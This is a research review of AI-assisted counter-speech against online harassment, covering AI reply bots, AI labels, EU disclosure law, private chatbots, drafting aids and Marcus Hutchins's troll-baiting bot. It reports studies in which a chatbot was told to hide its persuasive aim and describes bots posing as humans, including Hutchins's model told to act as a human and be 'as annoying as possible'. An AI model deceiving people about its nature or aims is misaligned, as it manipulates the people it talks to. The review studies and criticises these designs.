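Two research assistants also rated how closely samples of the replies addressed the post, from 1 to 5. Reddit users' replies often scored 4 or 5, and replies from a plain prompt scored about 3. The replies that Llama 2 wrote after training for good outcomes had a median of 1.5. In one example, a user wrote that they wouldn't help a feminist who had voted for immigration if she were on fire. Llama 2 objected to ignoring anyone's well-being and recommended "empathy, understanding, and constructive dialogue", but didn't address the user's views on feminism or immigration.

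People write vague replies too, though. The paid workers' median was 2.5, below the plain prompt's. Many of them reused lines such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", and the assistants sometimes mistook these for AI writing.

The assistants were very good at identifying AI replies from three of the four methods, with F1 scores between 0.94 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the fine-tuned replies they scored 0.55, little better than guessing. They recognised 64 percent of those replies as AI but also labelled 52 percent of the human ones as AI.

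The assistants read hundreds of replies looking for ones written by machines, while a harasser sees one reply and may be too annoyed to wonder who wrote it. Newer models can also write short, rough sentences when asked. Song and colleagues assume that sounding human makes counter-speech more effective, but they didn't measure the effect of any of the replies.

### Replies tailored to the harasser

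A fine-tuned reply can sound more human and still be worse. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Contextualized Counterspeech* that tailored replies could be more persuasive without getting worse in other ways. But their fuller account from July 2026, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, adds that many kinds of tailoring lowered quality.

The team had Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums on US politics, using 36 different setups. Some setups gave the model up to two earlier messages from the thread. Others gave it ten of the harasser's past comments or a summary of twenty. In several, the team also fine-tuned the model on collections of counter-speech, ordinary Reddit arguments, or both.

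In a preregistered experiment, 4,797 people recruited online rated replies from seven of the set-ups. About half saw only the toxic comment and the reply. The others also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the harasser.

The model wrote each of the paper's "generic" replies for a particular comment, with no other information, so they aren't generic in the sense used here. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of tailoring and can't show whether any of them would beat a prewritten message, such as the warning that did best in Bär and colleagues' test.

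Light tailoring helped a little. People who saw only the comment and reply judged replies more suitable and more likely to persuade the harasser than the baseline's when the model had the thread and the harasser's past comments, with no fine-tuning. Among people who also saw the context, only the set-up that used the thread alone was judged clearly more likely to persuade the harasser.

All four fine-tuned set-ups did worse than the baseline on almost everything, although people thought their replies sounded more human. The replies were about a quarter as long as the others, and many didn't work as counter-speech. In the worst set-up, 91 percent of replies contained no request, instruction or appeal to a rule, and 9 percent were toxic. That model was given the same thread and past comments as the best-liked one, so the extra training caused the failure, not the information about the harasser.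 Nearly a fifth of the Reddit exchanges in the training material were toxic, which gave the model plenty of bad examples to copy.

People rated only seven of the 36 set-ups, and the team had chosen six of those using automatic scores. The scores were a poor guide, since the two set-ups that people liked best ranked near the bottom on them. Some of the 29 set-ups that nobody rated may be better.

### Why a persuasive-looking reply may not calm anyone

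The people in this experiment preferred replies that sounded like a moderator, even though they thought those replies sounded the most like a machine. It may be reasonable to want such a reply under somebody else's insult, but it's much less clear that Colin wants to receive one.

The team acknowledges that these ratings aren't evidence of changed behaviour. The raters were guessing how a reply would affect someone else, and had not themselves been rebuked in front of their friends. They agreed little on which replies were better. A rater may also find a reply persuasive because it puts the harasser in his place, which could be what provokes him.

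Successful replies may not work by persuasion, either, since some harassers may delete a post only because they fear for their jobs. In Hemphill and colleagues' test, other users' upvotes also poorly predicted what harassers did next. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) cautiously treats empathy and persuasiveness as qualities readers perceive in a text, not as measures of its actual effect.

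Bär and colleagues could test the connection with little extra work, because they already have more than a thousand AI-written replies and know what each recipient did over the next two weeks. They could ask people to rate the replies, then check whether recipients of highly rated ones behaved better, after allowing for how nasty the original posts were.

### What an AI label does

Several experiments have changed the label on a text and left the words alone, though none of them involved a reply to abuse.

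Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance.

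The data don't rule out that labels reduce the effect by up to 2.9 points, or about 30 percent. Older people responded about three points less to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written. Of the people who saw no label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message and 39 percent thought a person had. So even without a label, some readers suspect that a bot wrote the reply.

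*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

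A third group saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including an instruction to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the bot colder and more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier.

A public rebuke has no hidden purpose to disclose. Colin can see what "we don't talk to each other like that here" is for, so he may start out as guarded as the people who had read the bot's instructions. If so, an AI label might do little further damage. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their results don't cover labels on posts in a feed like Colin's, where people may not know who wrote what.

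Labels seem to affect what people think of a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged identical comments under different labels, and their clearest preference was for those they believed a person had written. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that an AI label made information seem less accurate but had limited other effects. People may rate a text lower for being AI-written and still find its argument convincing.

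All of these experiments concern information or argument, where the author should matter least. The case for paying student athletes is equally good whoever makes it. But a rebuke works partly by letting Colin know what somebody thinks of him. In Munger's small experiment, it made a difference who sent the message, though none of the senders claimed to be a machine. This suggests that an AI label would weaken a reply that says "we don't do that here" more than one that gives a fact about Dana's years at the bus depot.

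### What experienced repliers fear

Mun and colleagues interviewed ten people who regularly answer hate speech, from countries including Ethiopia, Cameroon, France and the United States. One warned that if people discover that a reply is automated, "it loses all credibility". Another thought that anyone trying to be genuine had to "be a genuine human". Discovery matters most for repliers who have built up an audience that trusts them, because they could lose that trust over one automated reply.

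The interviewee from Cameroon complained about wording, saying that AI models learn mostly from Western text and that hate speech in Cameroon differs from hate speech in the United States.

Several of the fears concerned the people replying more than the harasser. One interviewee compared automated replies to online petitions, which were once rare enough to mean something and now let people feel that "I've already done my bit". Another thought that using bots would make repliers no better than the people who spread hate with them. Many of the ten interviewees saw answering hatred as a moral duty, and it isn't clear that someone fulfills that duty by having software reply.

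The 342 ordinary social media users that Mun and colleagues surveyed were keener on automation. Some wanted an AI to reply in their place so that they wouldn't have to face the response. One liked the "plausible deniability" of being able to blame the tool if a reply went wrong. For Colin, that is the most extreme case of a reply with no person behind it, since even the sender isn't prepared to stand by it.

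These fears come from people whom a partner organisation already knew. They show why volunteers might refuse a tool, but not that harassers ignore replies written with one. An experiment on a different subject suggests that some of the fear is overdone, at least for writing aids. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to answer posts sceptical of vaccines, either alone or with one of three AI tools. People who used AI felt that the tone was less their own, rating it about 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who wrote alone. But users of two of the three tools gave about the same rating as those who wrote alone for how well the message reflected their real thoughts.

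In a small forum, tone alone may reveal that someone used AI to write a reply. If Ruth normally writes one-line comments without capital letters, a polished paragraph under her name will look odd to everybody who knows her. She might do better to ask the tool for the fact she needs and write the reply herself.

### What EU law requires of a reply bot

Mun and colleagues recommend that bots that post automated replies disclose that they aren't human. They find it harder to say how much a person should disclose about using AI to draft a reply.

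The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. Its transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The Commission lists chatbots and AI agents as examples, so a bot that replies to strangers unattended should count.

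The law makes an exception when the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the text of *Art. 50 AI Act* on ai-act-law.eu. An account with "bot" in its name and a robot for a portrait might qualify. The account that Bilewicz and colleagues gave a man's name and a taste for jazz would not, and neither would an unattended bot using human-looking accounts like those of Bär and colleagues. The Act doesn't prescribe a design for the notice, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, but a line in a profile that Colin never opens would hardly inform him.

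Providers of systems that generate text must also mark it in a form that software can detect, though Colin wouldn't see the mark. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Writing aids are different, because Ruth knows she is using AI and it is she who replies to Colin. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to require a notice to him. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that organisations must label AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, although the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

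The law requires a bot to disclose that it is a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose the people behind it. If AI replies are weaker because no person seems to stand behind them, a bare "AI-generated" label gives Colin a reason not to care. A volunteer group could truthfully add that three named members had read the reply and agreed with it.

The same approach would let researchers run much of the missing experiment without deceiving anyone. Volunteers could draft every reply with AI, check it, and toss a coin to decide whether to add "I used AI to help write this" before posting it themselves. Both versions would be true, and comparing what harassers did next would show how much the disclosure weakens a reply.

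## Private chatbots and writing assistants

Ruth's volunteers would still post where everyone in the forum can see. Some software avoids a public exchange by messaging the harasser privately, or by asking them to reconsider a post before it goes up. With writing aids, the reply is still public, but a person chooses the words and signs it. The studies below cover insults, hate speech and arguments about guns or vaccines, and none follows one person's harassment of another over time.

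### A private talk about a removed comment

For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), the largest test of private conversation, Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums between August 2023 and April 2024. They looked for people who had just had a comment removed that the Perspective API also scored as toxic. The examples they print range from a complaint about stupid politicians to a message calling somebody's parents losers, so some of these people had insulted another user and some had only been rude.

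The researchers privately messaged 7,393 people to ask if they would talk to a chatbot, and 893 agreed. They then randomly chose 553 of those who agreed for a conversation, while the other 340 heard nothing more and served as the control group. Because everyone in both groups had agreed, willingness to talk can't explain a difference between them. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at first and switched to GPT-4 during the experiment.

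In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" It then followed no set style, told stories about the harm toxic comments do, or talked about the forum's rules and norms, depending on the group. Many people found it condescending. For the second wave, Foote and colleagues told the bot to be casual and not to dwell on particular comments. It opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

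| | First wave: asked about the removed comment | Second wave: asked a general question |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed to take part | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Assigned to a chatbot | 305 | 248 |
| Answered its first question | 272 | 184 |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The gentler opening looks much better, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two waves, and the invitation changed along with the question. The first invitation said the bot had flagged a toxic comment. The second only offered a chat about how the person used Reddit, and fewer than half as many people accepted. If each version went to 1,000 people and everyone who accepted got a chatbot, the first would produce about 21 reflective conversations and 51 hostile ones, and the second about 23 reflective and 7 or 8 hostile.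 So the gentler version may just have given angry people less reason to accept, without making anyone more thoughtful. That is still useful if the aim is to avoid hostile exchanges.

The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. Some people reflected without remorse, like the one who enjoyed venting from behind a keyboard with no real consequences. Others were surprisingly open, and one described being lonely, asking for help online and lashing out when strangers mocked them. People who tried to provoke the bot, including one who asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?", usually got bored because its replies never turned angry.

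We can only roughly estimate whether privacy made people less hostile, because there was no public version of the bot to compare. In Gennaro and colleagues' Twitter experiment, up to 12 percent of the people who got a public reply answered with more abuse. By the estimate above, about 5 percent of the people invited in Foote and colleagues' first wave would have become hostile, and under 1 percent in the second. But the platforms and the abuse also differed, and an invitation is easier to ignore than a rebuke under your own post.

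Privacy clearly does change who has to read the hostility. If Colin swears at a bot in his private messages, Dana gets no notification. But she also gets no sign that anyone is on her side, and the other members learn nothing about what the forum tolerates.

### Why good conversations didn't lead to better comments

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after. They measured average toxicity, the share of toxic comments, and how much people posted in the forum and on Reddit as a whole. They also checked whether moderators removed anything else and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. People assigned a chatbot did no better or worse than the control group on any of these measures.

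That is decent evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one. In the first wave, the average toxicity of people with a chatbot fell by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a range from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.15. In the second wave it rose by 0.05, with a range from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.22. Hangartner and colleagues' empathy message reduced xenophobic tweets by 0.10 standard deviations, and neither wave rules out an effect of that size. The groups also include people who agreed to chat but never answered, about a quarter of them in the second wave. Including them keeps the comparison fair but dilutes any effect of the conversations.

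The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap between what people told the bot and what they did next. People may have given the answers they thought were expected. They may have meant what they said but failed to follow through, since many already knew they had behaved badly. They may have improved in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure, perhaps by being kinder to others. Foote and colleagues also checked whether the bot had helped some people and annoyed others into behaving worse, but people who had reflective or hostile conversations changed no differently from the rest.

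The explanation they find most convincing is that the people who had good conversations seldom offended anyway, so there was little to improve. In support, they report that people whose earlier comments were more toxic had more hostile conversations. That link is real but much weaker than they make it sound. In the text, they describe a rise of 0.801 in the probability of a hostile conversation as earlier toxicity goes from low to high, but 0.801 is a coefficient for a rescaled variable, not a probability. The unscaled figures in the same table imply a rise of 7 or 8 percentage points, and the model explains less than 5 percent of the variation. More toxic people were also somewhat less reflective, but that could be chance.

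Well over half the control group had at least one more comment removed in the following four weeks. Moderators remove comments for many reasons besides toxicity, but these people still seem to have had room to improve. Failure to follow through seems at least as likely an explanation as having nothing to improve. If so, a better model might not help much, even though today's are far ahead of GPT-4, but a follow-up message the next week might. Foote and colleagues suggest sending one, along with asking for commitments and letting people who engage in good faith get a ban reversed.

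### A pause before posting

Twitter tested something simpler on far more people. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week test that began in late February 2021. Two of the three researchers worked for Twitter. When someone tried to send an offensive reply, a prompt showed them the text and asked if they wanted to review it. They could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. Half of the 219,052 people in the test got these prompts, and the rest got none.

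Over the six weeks, people who got prompts sent 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4 percent fewer than the 6.2 in the control group. The prompt seems to have prevented some abuse without reducing the number of replies people sent overall. In some of the counter-speech experiments, by contrast, people posted less of everything.

A fall of 6.4 percent is small given that people revised 22 percent of the prompted replies and cancelled 9 percent. The gap exists partly because a revised insult can still be an insult, and partly because Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day. The average person in the prompted group saw about two prompts in six weeks but sent nearly three times that many offensive replies, so most of the abuse went out without a prompt.

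People in the prompted group also wrote fewer offensive replies later, and their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive answers from others. This last result may be the most useful for the question of escalation, because it suggests that stopping or softening one insult prevents some of the insults that would have followed.

When they first saw the prompt, habitual offenders revised and cancelled their replies about as often as people who offended only once, although Katsaros and colleagues had expected them to ignore it. The effect wore off with repetition, and by the fifth prompt people were much more likely to send the reply unchanged. If Colin saw a prompt every time he was rude, he might soon start dismissing it automatically.

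The software checked how offensive a reply was, not whether the recipient deserved it. It would have prompted Ruth too if she had typed what she really thought of Colin. That makes a prompt an odd but plausible tool for counter-speech, since people who answer abuse are often rude themselves.

### How a drafting aid works

CounterQuill, which Ding, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, built at Virginia Tech, slows people down much more than a prompt does. It is meant to teach people to answer hate speech and uses an OpenAI model for feedback and rewriting. If Ruth used it to answer Colin's line about the kitchen, she would go through these steps:

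1. **Learning.** She reads short explanations of hate speech, open and implied, and of counter-speech, especially the empathetic kind. Then she answers four multiple-choice questions.
2. **Marking up the post.** She highlights in yellow whom the post attacks, and in green the words that demean them. The software shows her marks beside a reference answer.
3. **Reflecting.** She writes down what stereotype the post relies on and how it might affect Dana's sense of safety or belonging. The AI comments on her answers and suggests ideas for a reply, and she saves the ones she likes.
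4. **Drafting.** A text box opens with a draft already in it, made from her own answers.
5. **Revising.** She selects a sentence and asks the AI to correct it, make it more empathetic or work in one of her notes. She can accept the new version or ask for another.

Ding and colleagues tried this with 20 people. Each picked one hateful post from a set of examples, worked through the steps and gave an interview. Most liked being able to rewrite one sentence and keep the rest, and 14 described the result as their own. One said of the reflection questions, "If I didn't answer those questions, I might have been more offensive."

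That remark is the best evidence that CounterQuill might reduce escalation, and it's only one person's guess about themselves. The study had no group writing without the tool, nobody posted anything, and nobody who had written a hateful post read a reply. People also spent an average of 41 minutes with the software, so Colin would probably have moved on to another thread before Ruth finished. Ding and colleagues accept that this is too slow for experienced repliers and hope the skills will last, but they didn't follow up to see whether they did.

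*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* describes a quicker tool that runs inside the browser. The user pastes in a hateful comment, adds an idea of their own, which the tool requires, and says whether they belong to the group under attack. A Llama model then offers three replies to choose from and edit. Ten people replied to three comments without the tool, then replied to the same comments with it.

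Writing with the tool took longer than writing alone, an average of 3.9 minutes compared with 2.5. Other participants rated the assisted replies as more empathetic (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.11) and slightly less toxic. But everyone used the tool second, after replying to the same comments alone, so practice may explain some of the difference. The raters also agreed little with one another.

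Some participants resented the empathy. The researchers had told the model to put empathy ahead of the user's wishes, so people who asked for sarcasm or plain facts often got sympathy for the hater. One participant responded to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from" with "No, I don't understand." Members of the group under attack disliked the empathy most. The researchers suggest letting users choose among several non-toxic styles. That seems right to me as a matter of both fairness and design, because it is a lot to expect targets to use a tool that only lets them be nice to the person insulting them.

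### Judging the drafts

*Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention* (Park, 2026) describes AllyGPT, a set of instructions for GPT-4o meant for bystanders who want to step in but don't know what to write. The model first decides how uncivil a post is and whether it attacks a person or a group. It then picks from five approaches: calling out the behaviour, correcting false claims, comforting the target, advising the target to leave, or changing the subject. Three psychology graduate students rated its replies to 996 abusive posts, along with a fixed reminder of Reddit's rules and replies GPT-4o wrote from a one-line request.

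| Average rating out of 5 | Fixed reminder | GPT-4o, one-line request | AllyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users would like it | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| Would improve the discussion | 3.81 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| Would change the abuser's behaviour | 3.06 | 3.83 | 3.45 |

Raters thought the psychology made the replies worse. They found AllyGPT too direct and too quick to assume a poster's motives, and one worried about an "argumentative tone". Its disadvantage was larger when the post attacked one person, which is the case closest to harassment. It could also be clumsy, as when it answered a racist joke about Black fathers, aimed at nobody in the conversation, by telling "the person affected" that it might be best to step away for a while.

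However, there is some reason to doubt the raters' guesses. They put the fixed message last on every measure, but in Bär and colleagues' experiment on X, a ready-made message was the only one that reduced hateful posts. The two messages said different things, and the result on X may have been due to chance. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be wary of choosing a tool by how good its replies look to people who aren't receiving them.

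In the vaccine experiment by Li and colleagues, writers also rated their own replies as more effective when AI helped, at 6.0 to 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.7 when they wrote alone. The help mostly made replies longer and denser with information. That might persuade someone who doubts a vaccine, but it could make replies to abuse less effective if the German Twitter study was right that plain opinions calmed discussions better than facts did.

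In Li and colleagues' experiment, people randomly assigned to use AI were no more willing to post their counter-speech than people without it. Li and colleagues still argue that AI will bring more people into counter-speech, because participants who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. But people who are confident in their replies may already be more inclined to post.

### The person at the other end

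*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that surveyed people who received AI-assisted messages. In October 2022, the researchers paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online conversations. In some pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, which sometimes suggested three rewordings when that person tried to send a message. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's right to hold that view, and the third was simply more polite. The person could choose a suggestion, edit it or send the original.

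In conversations about guns, people accepted two-thirds of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions. The messages became more polite without changing the subject, and afterwards people felt better understood and were more willing to respect their opponents' views. These benefits went mainly to the partner without the assistant. Opinions on guns didn't change, and Argyle and colleagues hadn't wanted them to.

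So a person can send words that a machine suggested, and the reader can feel better treated. It's unclear whether Colin would. These partners had agreed to a private conversation with someone who disagreed with them about a policy. They hadn't insulted anyone and had no friends watching. It's also much easier to tell an opponent "I can see you care a lot about this issue" when the issue is gun control than when they've said you belong in the kitchen.

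Only 44 percent of participants had conversations that reached the planned length. To judge the effect of more suggestions, Argyle and colleagues compared people whose conversations were equally long. This comparison is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed, an assumption their tests supported.

### Better replies, but more of them

Williams (2025), in *Exploring AI Counterspeech Tools for Content Moderation*, summarises interviews with 15 content creators on Chinese platforms, with followings from about 1,500 to over two million. They thought a writing assistant could stop them from replying in anger and help when they were stuck, but worried that it could also draw them into longer exchanges with haters and take more time and emotional energy than it saved.

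An assistant could make each of Ruth's replies less likely to provoke an insult and still leave her with more insults overall, because she might reply more often. Suppose each reply she writes alone has a 30 percent chance of drawing another insult, and an assistant cuts that to 20 percent. If she would have replied once but now replies three times because it's easy, she can expect 0.6 insults instead of 0.3.

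It isn't clear that assistance makes people reply more. The browser tool slowed writing, and Li and colleagues found that people were no more willing to post. But neither study let people carry on an argument, and a tool that offers a new reply each time Colin responds would work quite differently from one that starts with a lesson. To address the creators' worry, a designer could have the assistant suggest stopping after one reply.

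The creators had similar doubts about software that invites followers to help. They liked that it might bring in people who know them and write in their own words, but worried that it might also attract the angriest fans. They based all these opinions on descriptions of the tools, not on using them.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have measured how harassers respond when a person drafts a reply with AI, edits it and posts it as their own. The studies of CounterQuill, the browser tool and AllyGPT ended before anyone posted a reply, as did the vaccine experiment. Argyle and colleagues measured how recipients responded, but those recipients were not abusive.

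The closest evidence comes from the two experiments on X, where a person checked every AI-written reply before it went out. The replies came from an account that belonged to nobody in particular, so the person checking them wasn't speaking for themselves. Ruth, by contrast, would choose which post to answer, edit the draft and face the consequences, and Colin would know who she was.

Volunteers could fill this gap with a fairly cheap trial. Each time a volunteer picked an abusive post to answer, software would decide at random whether to offer help with the draft. In the Reddit threads Song and colleagues studied, 20 percent of harassers came back with another hateful comment. If assistance cut that to 15 percent, about 900 posts in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The volunteers would also need to count the posts they gave up on, since a tool that makes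 people reconsider may prevent some arguments by persuading them not to reply. They should also count every later message in the thread to see whether the creators are right.

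## Automated replies at large scale

Software that posts unattended can send many replies at once, while a volunteer with a writing aid still sends one at a time. GPT-4's replies to Polish posts about refugees cost about five cents each in 2023, and a model running on somebody's own computer costs only the electricity. A site could answer every abusive post within seconds, and Colin could get forty replies in a month instead of one.

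Automated replies were rare in the field experiments. Hemphill and colleagues' bot posted about 15 replies a day across all of Reddit, so hardly anyone would have seen them often enough to expect them or tire of them.

### Rebuking people who insulted nobody

Detection errors matter more as volume grows. In a forum where 5 percent of comments are insults, a bot that answered every comment flagged by Hemphill and colleagues' classifier would wrongly rebuke a commenter about five times for every two insults it caught.

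The proportion depends heavily on how common insults are. The figures in the table hold if the classifier catches 60 percent of insults and wrongly flags 8 percent of ordinary comments, as it did in testing.

| Insults as a share of 10,000 comments | Insults flagged | Ordinary comments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 792 | 7% |
| 5% | 300 | 760 | 28% |
| 12% | 720 | 704 | 51% |
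| 50% | 3,000 | 400 | 88% |

The last row matches the team's test set, which is why the classifier looked so accurate there.

The bot's second rule, which required an insulting word aimed at "you", must have removed many of the wrong flags, but the published accuracy figures cover only the classifier. In the 5 percent forum, the rule would have to discard about 96 percent of the wrong flags, without losing a single real insult, for nine in ten replies to be deserved. It would probably keep the wrong flag on "you can't call her an idiot", which Ruth might write in Dana's defence. It would also miss Colin insulting Dana to somebody else, because he'd call her "she".

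The other restrictions limited the harm from each mistake. The bot replied only in permitted forums and only once to each of fewer than 3,000 people, so nobody was wrongly rebuked more than once. The team acknowledges that some replies were mistakes. Without the one-reply limit or the second rule, somebody who posted 100 harmless comments would get about eight rebukes on average. Some people would get far more, because software tends to misread the same speakers repeatedly, including those who use African-American English.

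Newer detectors are much better than a 2019 classifier, but they would still make many mistakes on a large site. If a modern model caught 95 percent of insults and cleared 99 percent of ordinary comments, 83 percent of its flags would be right in a forum where 5 percent of comments are insults. If only 1 percent were insults, about half of its flags would be right. On a site with 10 million comments a day, 5 percent of them insults, the model would still wrongly accuse people 95,000 times a day.

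A human check, like the one in the Polish test on X, catches most of these problems, but the time it takes grows with the number of drafts. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,000 drafts takes about 83 hours.

### Thousands of volunteers at once

The closest evidence on volume comes from human repliers. Reconquista Internet, a German group formed in spring 2018 to oppose the far-right Reconquista Germanica, drew about 45,000 people to its chat server in its first week, according to *Countering hate on social media* (2020). For *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020), Garland, Young and colleagues collected 181,370 Twitter conversations from January 2015 to December 2018, all under posts by 23 German news organisations, journalists and politicians.

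Before the group formed, about 30 percent of the tweets were hateful and 13 percent were counter-speech. By September 2018, hate had fallen to about 25 percent and counter-speech had risen to 21 or 22 percent. Both stayed roughly level for the rest of the year.

More than half of that fall in hate could be dilution. In 100 tweets with the old mix, 30 are hateful and 13 are counter-speech. If volunteers add 11 more counter-speech tweets and nobody else changes what they post, counter-speech rises to 22 percent and hate falls to 27 percent, although the number of hateful tweets is the same. A bot could produce the same shift in an afternoon. Readers might still be better off because a smaller share of what they read would be abuse, but the target would receive just as much of it.

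Garland and colleagues trained their software on tweets by members of the two groups, so it labels a tweet "counter-speech" if it resembles Reconquista Internet's tweets, whether or not it answers anybody. One of their examples of counter-speech calls people who vote for the AfD, an anti-immigration party, supporters of Nazis. Tens of thousands of new members tweeting in Reconquista Internet's usual style would therefore raise the share of counter-speech by definition.

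After the far-right group organised but before anyone organised against it, days with more counter-speech tended to be followed by days with more hate and less counter-speech. Once Reconquista Internet existed, they tended to be followed by days with less hate and more counter-speech. Garland and colleagues suggest that organised attackers had gone after isolated objectors, who gave up, and that objectors lasted longer once they had company. If so, answering an organised group alone may make things worse.

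For several months after the group's early success, almost any tweet, whatever its content, tended to be followed by more hate in the conversation. That summer's street protests and a large counter-rally in October may explain this backlash and the recovery, but the researchers make no causal claims.

The group also shrank fast. It had 62,000 registered users at its peak in May and 4,000 to 5,000 active members within a few months. By the end of July it had started to split into smaller groups. Hate didn't return to its old level, which could mean that a norm outlasted the group or that the group had never been the main cause of the drop.

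Software can keep replying after volunteers lose interest, which is an argument for automating replies. But if volunteers helped by showing other people that they weren't alone, bots could do the same only by passing for people. Reconquista Germanica had done something similar, since each member usually ran several accounts, which made the group look larger than it was.

### Replies and reach

More replies may also bring the abuse more readers. Many ranking systems treat a busy thread as one people want to see, and a reply count doesn't distinguish objections from support. Spammers already exploit these systems. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) describes accounts that post masses of low-quality automated replies to inflate their own impressions and engagement.

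A reply helps the target if it reduces approval of the abuse by more than it widens the audience. In the Polish test, the bot's replies were associated with 8 percent fewer likes per view on posts that at least 100 more people saw. If the extra activity increased the audience by 9 percent, total likes would stay about the same and more people would have read the abuse. The test can't show whether that happened, because the posts that received replies differed too much from the others from the start.

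Likes and replies can also have different effects. Garland and colleagues found that hateful tweets usually started longer discussions than counter-speech did, while the two got similar numbers of likes. After Reconquista Internet formed, counter-speech gained on both measures. Liking counter-speech, as #iamhere members do, adds no notifications to Dana's phone and gives Colin nothing to answer. X bans automated likes, so a bot can't do this there.

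### A bot that keeps trolls arguing

In October 2026 Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, presented a bot that tries to prolong arguments, whereas most counter-speech tries to end them. He explained it in a clip on TikTok and Threads, which Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026) quotes at length.

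It works in four steps:

1. Somebody leaves a nasty comment under one of Hutchins's posts, and he reads through their account history.
2. If they look like a serial harasser, he adds them to a watchlist.
3. His program intercepts their later replies and passes them to a language model on his own computer.
4. The model answers automatically. Its instructions describe it as "a calm, confident human being" whose job is to "be as annoying as possible while still keeping them engaged".

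He argues that blocking trolls puts other people at risk because "trolls tend to spray and prey." When somebody thick-skinned ignores or blocks them, they move on to somebody who will be hurt. He also thinks that trolls are usually insecure and want to drag their target down, so a calm target annoys them and makes them try harder. The time they spend on the bot leaves them less time to harass people.

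Hutchins (2024) had already described this tactic in a November 2024 post about foreign influence campaigns, in which workers pose as Americans and argue about politics while being "as annoying as humanly possible". He judged that it works fairly well, even though the workers know little about American politics.

The argument depends on whether a troll has a fixed amount of time for abuse. Suppose a man insults strangers for an hour a day, posting one comment every three minutes. If he spends 20 minutes of that hour on the bot, it receives about seven of his 20 daily insults. If the bot provokes him into staying online 20 minutes longer, his other targets still get all 20.

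There is reason to expect the second outcome at least some of the time. In the quiz experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, a bad mood made people likelier to post something nasty, and this bot is meant to put people in a bad mood. Twitter's test of prompts also suggests that abuse is more like a habit than a set amount that people will post one way or another. People whose offensive replies Twitter interrupted wrote fewer of them later, with no sign that they had directed them at somebody else instead.

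The older objection is that replies reward harassers with attention. Garland and colleagues cite research on bullies, who often look for a crowd because attention gives them status and discourages resistance. A bot isn't a crowd, but the harasser doesn't know it's a bot, and Hutchins's followers can read the argument. An anonymous commenter on MetaFilter's *Feed the trolls*, discussing an earlier scheme for decoy accounts, suggested that decoys split a troll's attention but that some trolls enjoy the fight, so more targets may waste their time without discouraging them. This is only one person's guess, but it summarizes the disagreement well.

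The watchlist is the best part of the design. Hutchins reads each account's history before the bot replies, so he avoids most of the false accusations that a classifier would make. But at three minutes an account, reviewing 1,000 accounts would take him 50 hours. There is also no obvious way off the list, so someone who comes back to apologise might get a reply from a bot instructed to annoy them.

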